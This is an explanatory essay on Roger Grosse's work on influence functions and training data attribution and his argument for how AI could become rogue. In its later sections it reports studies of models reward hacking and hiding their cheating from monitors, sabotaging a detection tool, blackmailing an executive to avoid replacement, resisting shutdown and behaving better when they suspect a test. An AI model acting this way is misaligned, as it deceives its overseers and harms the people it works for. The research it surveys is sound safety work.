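The team noticed that word order mattered. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential training sequences all mentioned the office before the name. This might only have reflected how people usually write, so the team tested it with invented facts, such as that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. A reworded sentence kept its influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence sharply, and deleting everything about the presidency did not change what remained, which suggests that it came from the name alone. Order also mattered for translation. One set of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence score of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, close to the 0.020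 for the Mandarin text alone.

They suggested that this happens because a model starts processing the words it has read in its lower layers and forms its detailed prediction of the next word in its upper layers. Training on "George Washington was the first president" would therefore change how the lower layers represent Washington, but not how the upper layers predict his name.

All this evidence came from influence estimates, which describe small changes near the final weights. A month later, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported experiments with actual training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training text put the description before the name, the largest version supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came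 first, it supplied the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but the name from the description 0.0% of the time. Given one of those descriptions, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. The models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt.

In his talk, Grosse called this an experimental validation of his team's hypothesis. It is the strongest evidence from the period that influence functions can reveal something true about training, because the estimates pointed to a surprising failure that a different method then found. It does not show that influence functions rank individual documents correctly. Berglund and colleagues used fine-tuning, while the 2023 study examined pretraining. However, they noted that Allen-Zhu and Li had seen the same failure in models trained from scratch.

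Later work showed that the failure depends on how developers train the model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% of reversed facts right in a test where Llama got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks.

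### Pretraining only

Apart from the mismatch with retraining, the study's most serious limit is that it covered only pretraining. The assistant that refused to consent to a shutdown was a fine-tuned model, larger than any of the four that the team analysed. The study's results help explain how the model became capable of such a response, but not why it gave that response after fine-tuning. By Grosse's own account, fine-tuning is the stage that matters most for safety. He said in his talk that if language models ever began "scheming against us", the cause would probably be an unintended effect of fine-tuning.

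Fine-tuning is harder to analyse because many different sets of weights fit its smaller data set equally well. The weights the model ends up with depend on the optimizer's path and on what the model learned in pretraining. The study also held fixed the attention layers, which let a model relate words to one another. Because the method approximates the network as linear around its final weights, it cannot capture changes in which several layers develop a new mechanism together.

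### Attribution since 2023

Researchers have since tested influence functions on LLMs more directly, with mixed results. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the functions performed poorly in most settings. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse matrix and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. They also argued that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour, which better computation would not fix.

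Grosse's group has made progress on the first of these problems. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that EK-FAC estimates match retraining only modestly. Their method, ASTRA, starts with EK-FAC's answer and corrects it using the network's measured curvature. This takes a few hundred steps, while LiSSA may need thousands. ASTRA's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the results of retraining in many settings, and often 0.6 when the team averaged over several trained models. For a convolutional network, averaging with ASTRA gave 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Poor computation therefore caused part of the earlier mismatch, though a correlation of 0.6 still leaves many individual predictions wrong.

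In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, again including Grosse, addressed the assumption that there is a single best set of weights. Two training runs on the same data give different models because the initial weights and the batches are random. They therefore studied how removing an example changes the distribution of possible models. They proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of following an example's effect through every step of a long training run, even when the loss has many minima. This gives influence functions a justification separate from the PBRF. They also identified examples whose removal makes the outcome of training more or less variable while barely changing the average.

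Other groups have looked for alternatives. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards and away from a text it has generated, then measure which training examples' losses change most. They report better results than earlier methods. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of influence functions that avoids the Hessian.

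The work closest to the gap Grosse identified is *Concept Influence* (2026), which studies fine-tuning. Standard influence functions often favour training examples that merely share words with the query, so *Concept Influence* measures influence on a direction inside the network that represents a trait, such as malice, instead of on a single output. Its main test was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. A model with 7 billion weights scored about 1% for malice after training on all the insecure code, and about 10% after training on only the most influential part. This result is more convincing than a list of plausible-looking documents because the researchers retrained the model and saw the change that the influence scores predicted. Simpler approximations ran more than 20 times faster and often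 did as well, but were less reliable when the evaluation differed greatly from the training data.

As a mentor in the MATS research programme, Grosse offers projects on improving attribution methods and on using them to study emergent misalignment and out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training that are not in the prompt.

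## His argument that AI could cause a catastrophe

Grosse signed two public warnings about AI in 2023. Neither explains how a language model would come to carry out a harmful plan of its own. He proposed an explanation in a talk in October 2024, and later experiments provide evidence about most of its steps.

### The two statements

Grosse signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories gives his affiliations as the University of Toronto and Anthropic. Hinton, Duvenaud and several other Toronto professors also signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

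The statement contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so signing it commits a person to very little. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign sincerely, since a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted a text short enough to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

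The other statement Grosse signed is much more demanding. It came out of the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford in October 2023, and appears in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Its 19 signatories accepted that future AI systems might escape human control altogether and that AI might threaten humanity's existence "in the coming decades". They called on governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also said developers should show regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced systems will not cross agreed red lines, and should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The list of signatories gives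 Grosse's posts at Toronto and the Vector Institute but not Anthropic, whose work these rules would cover.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

Critics quickly accused the signatories of the May statement of self-interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected the campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then gained a say in writing it. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the newspaper, had argued in March that talk of apocalypse helped someone in Sam Altman's position market his products. An essay in Undark extended the charge to scientists, who can make their work look important by convincing the public that AI could end human existence. It predicted that such warnings would lead to workshops,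 vague white papers and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories.

That version fits Grosse better than the one about executives, because he has received grants for alignment research. The charge is also more plausible for the May statement than for the October one. Executives could sign the May sentence without giving anything up, whereas the heads of the major AI companies had not signed a March letter calling for a six-month pause. Requiring companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety would be expensive for them. It is less clear whether registration and audits would hurt large companies, which can afford them more easily than small rivals or people who release open models.

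A person's motives for giving a warning can be a reason to examine it more closely, but they can't show that it is false. Judging whether AI could cause a catastrophe requires assessing the argument, which Grosse set out in more detail the following year.

### "On the origin of rogue AI"

Grosse gave the talk on 16 October 2024, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. He wrote in the abstract that one of the most worrying scenarios is an AI carrying out a malign plan that no human intended. Classical arguments for this danger assumed an idealized agent that plans far ahead, and he conceded that such agents "seemingly bear little relationship" to today's LLMs. The mesa-optimizers discussed in his 2021 seminar were closer to these agents because they search over plans internally. In his 2024 argument, the important search happens outside the model, which does not need to start with a goal.

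The argument starts with pretraining, which Grosse said makes complex behaviours "more compressible", meaning that they can be specified with a shorter description. For example, a network with random weights would need to learn grammar, the idea of a customer and something about what pleases people before it could flatter a customer to get a good rating. A pretrained model already has all of that, so a sentence of instruction or a small change to its weights can produce the behaviour.

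Pretraining can make the search vastly shorter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a behaviour takes 100 bits to specify. A random guess gets all the bits right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a blind search needs about 10³⁰ trials. At a billion trials per second, that would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe. If pretraining cuts the description to 10 bits, about 1,000 trials are enough.

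Grosse next argues that compressibility "creates smoother fitness landscapes for evolutionary searches". An evolutionary search tries variants and keeps those that score best. Its fitness landscape is the score of every possible variant, and the landscape is smooth if small changes to a variant usually alter its score only a little. The search can then improve step by step instead of relying on a lucky guess. Reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, uses gradients rather than mutation, but it also selects among behaviours the model tries. Developers also select when they choose between prompts or finished models.

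He then argued that such searches could lead to three tendencies. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to reward. Consequentialism means choosing actions for their results, which can include harmful actions if they work. Punishment means making others worse off for what they have done, which can be useful if it changes how they behave later. Grosse concluded that, if the hypothesis is correct, scaling LLMs further will make catastrophe possible in several ways that had existed only in philosophers' thought experiments.

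Even if the earlier steps hold, the conclusion depends on further conditions. A model with all three tendencies could still be too weak to do much damage, or its developers could catch it in time.

### Small changes, large effects

The claim about compressibility has good support. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta fine-tuned the pretrained model RoBERTa by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection spread across all the weights. This was enough to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at recognizing paraphrases. They also found that longer pretraining reduced how many numbers were needed, and that larger models tended to need fewer. Grosse's conclusion requires this link to scale.

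Harmful behaviour can be just as compact. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced broadly harmful behaviour in a model with 14 billion weights by training only a rank-one change, made up of two vectors, to one of its matrices.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), by Qiu, Gan and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test of the next step. They fine-tuned models with billions of weights by adding random noise to the weights, scoring the resulting variants and moving towards the better ones. Only 30 variants per round were enough to improve the models' reasoning, which is a small number for a search over billions of weights. They did not run the same search on networks without pretraining, so the study shows that the search is easy but not that pretraining made it easy. The evolutionary method was also less prone to reward hacking than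 ordinary reinforcement learning, which complicates Grosse's argument because it means the kind of search matters.

### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Models do learn reward hacks during reinforcement learning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that was being trained on programming tasks and learned on its own to end the program before all the tests had run. The environment counted this as success. When the team also penalized the model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

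Finished models also cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When one task asked for a faster program, o3 found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already computed. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought o3 probably cheated more on the first set because it could see the scoring code.

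A model that cheats on a programming test is only a nuisance. But bad behaviour can spread beyond the narrow task a model was trained on, which is called emergent misalignment, and this suggests how such cheating could lead towards a catastrophe.

In the original study, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They adapted the code from *Sleeper Agents*, the Anthropic study to which Grosse had contributed. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% on a wider set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the eight questions. The effect almost disappeared in a control experiment, where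 the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class.

The control shows that the change depended on what the insecure code implied about the assistant that wrote it, not on the code alone. Grosse's idea of compressibility may explain why. A model trained on many stories and arguments already represents malicious characters, and "act like one of these" is a much shorter change than thousands of separate rules for writing bad code. A search that rewards bad code can therefore also produce the character's other malicious behavior.

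Betley's team trained a model directly on examples of bad behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic instead let a model learn it through reinforcement learning. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real Anthropic programming environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also scored higher on tests of other kinds of misalignment. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

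This is the best evidence for Grosse's third step, because selection for a high score produced harmful tendencies that nobody was rewarding. But the documents had made it easier for the model to learn to cheat, and the team had picked environments where cheating would work. The result therefore shows that reward hacking can lead to harmful tendencies, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

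### Consequentialism and punishment

The evidence on the other two tendencies is thinner. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. A model would learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Choosing a harmful act because it prevents an unwanted result is consequentialism in Grosse's sense. However, the researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid replacement, and they tested finished models, so the experiment does not show that a search produced the tendency.

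Punishment has appeared in an experiment with an actual evolutionary process. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a game in which each could give away resources and the recipient got double the amount. The best-scoring half survived into the next generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after seeing those of the survivors. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, and did even better when they could spend resources to reduce another agent's. Groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents gained nothing from that option. Punishment can therefore be advantageous under selection, but here it supported cooperation, which is very different from an AI punishing people for trying to correct it.

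### Selection can also favour good behaviour

The generous Claude agents point to a general objection, which is that pretraining makes honesty and kindness as compressible as deceit, so an easier search should find good behaviour more easily too. Developers already use reinforcement learning to make assistants helpful and harmless. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a model that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned.

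MacDiarmid's team found an even simpler remedy. They told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. So reward hacking does not have to lead to broader misalignment if the training does not present it as wrongdoing.

The objection refutes any claim that selection must produce rogue AI, but Grosse claimed only that it could. Selection also stops being neutral between good and bad behaviour when what is measured differs from what is intended. The search then favours whatever scores well on the measure, and it favours good behaviour only to the extent that someone can recognize and reward it. Ordinary safety training in the Anthropic experiment had this weakness, and afterwards the model behaved well in conversations like those used in the training but remained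 misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

### Imitation and self-preservation

Grosse takes seriously the possibility that the models in these results are only playing parts. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it wanted to be human and was afraid of being shut down. Grosse told the University of Toronto Magazine that he didn't think the chatbot was conscious or really expressing fear. It could have been echoing science fiction, as his influence-function study suggested for the assistant that objected to a shutdown. He said it "would be much more concerning" if some part of training rewarded self-preservation and produced a survival instinct.

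The two explanations for self-preserving behaviour lead to different predictions. If a model is imitating a story, its behaviour should change when the prompt no longer resembles one. If training has rewarded self-preservation, the behaviour should persist across very different settings, because it helped the model score well in all of them. Grosse's argument does not require the model to be conscious in the second case. He thinks it can make sense to describe a model as having goals if it is "behaving as if it had a goal, even though it wasn't programmed in".

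The blackmail experiment gives some evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not just acting out the drama the researchers seemed to want. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If it had been performing for the researchers, it should not have behaved so much better when it suspected a test. This is only a correlation, though, because whatever led the model to say it was in a test could also have led it to behave well.

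Emergent misalignment blurs Grosse's distinction between imitated and rewarded behaviour. In MacDiarmid's experiment, training rewarded cheating, and the model then behaved like a type of character it had probably learned from text, so the behaviour came from imitation and was reinforced by reward. A model that is only playing a role can still be dangerous once it can act, because a blackmail email does the same harm whether or not the sender has a lasting goal. The distinction matters more for the remedy. A developer can correct an imitated role by changing the prompt or adding examples, but a tendency that is rewarded throughout training would come back unless the rewards changed.

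### Capability and the need for safety cases

For years, the simplest reply to arguments like Grosse's was that models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe. Their assessment covered the models in use in the summer of 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though evaluators at METR also reviewed the assessment.

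Even then, limited capability was only part of the explanation. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that without monitoring, the models of the time could already "do a lot of quite scary things". The reply also applies only to those models, while Grosse's argument was always about what continued scaling would make possible. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three US state AI safety laws similarly warned that the leading laboratories' rush to build highly capable systems before solving alignment and safety could end in catastrophe. They urged the laboratories to agree on a slower pace until safety research caught up.

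He made a similar point on the podcast *What Now? AI*, according to a University of Toronto summary. He said that as models climb "the ladder of different AI capabilities", developers face new requirements to keep the models secure from bad actors and to be able to make sure the models won't intentionally carry out harmful plans. He said at a panel discussion that making the case for such safeguards would take new research ideas and principles (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion*).

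He is trying to supply some of them through his Schmidt Sciences project. The project is part of AI2050, a programme that funds researchers for two years, according to the University of Toronto's *Roger Grosse and Florian Shkurti awarded fellowships from Schmidt Sciences*. He wants methods for detecting what a stage of training has changed. In a case of emergent misalignment, for example, a developer who checked only the quality of the model's code would miss the change in its character. Training data attribution could help by identifying the examples responsible.

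The project also aims to put an upper limit on the probability of rare dangerous behaviour, which is hard to do with ordinary testing. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, and at that rate a model used a billion times could still fail 1,000 times. The tests would also have to resemble real use, which is hard to ensure if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

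In 2024 Grosse sketched several safety arguments for models more capable than those that existed then, but he said none of them fully succeeded.
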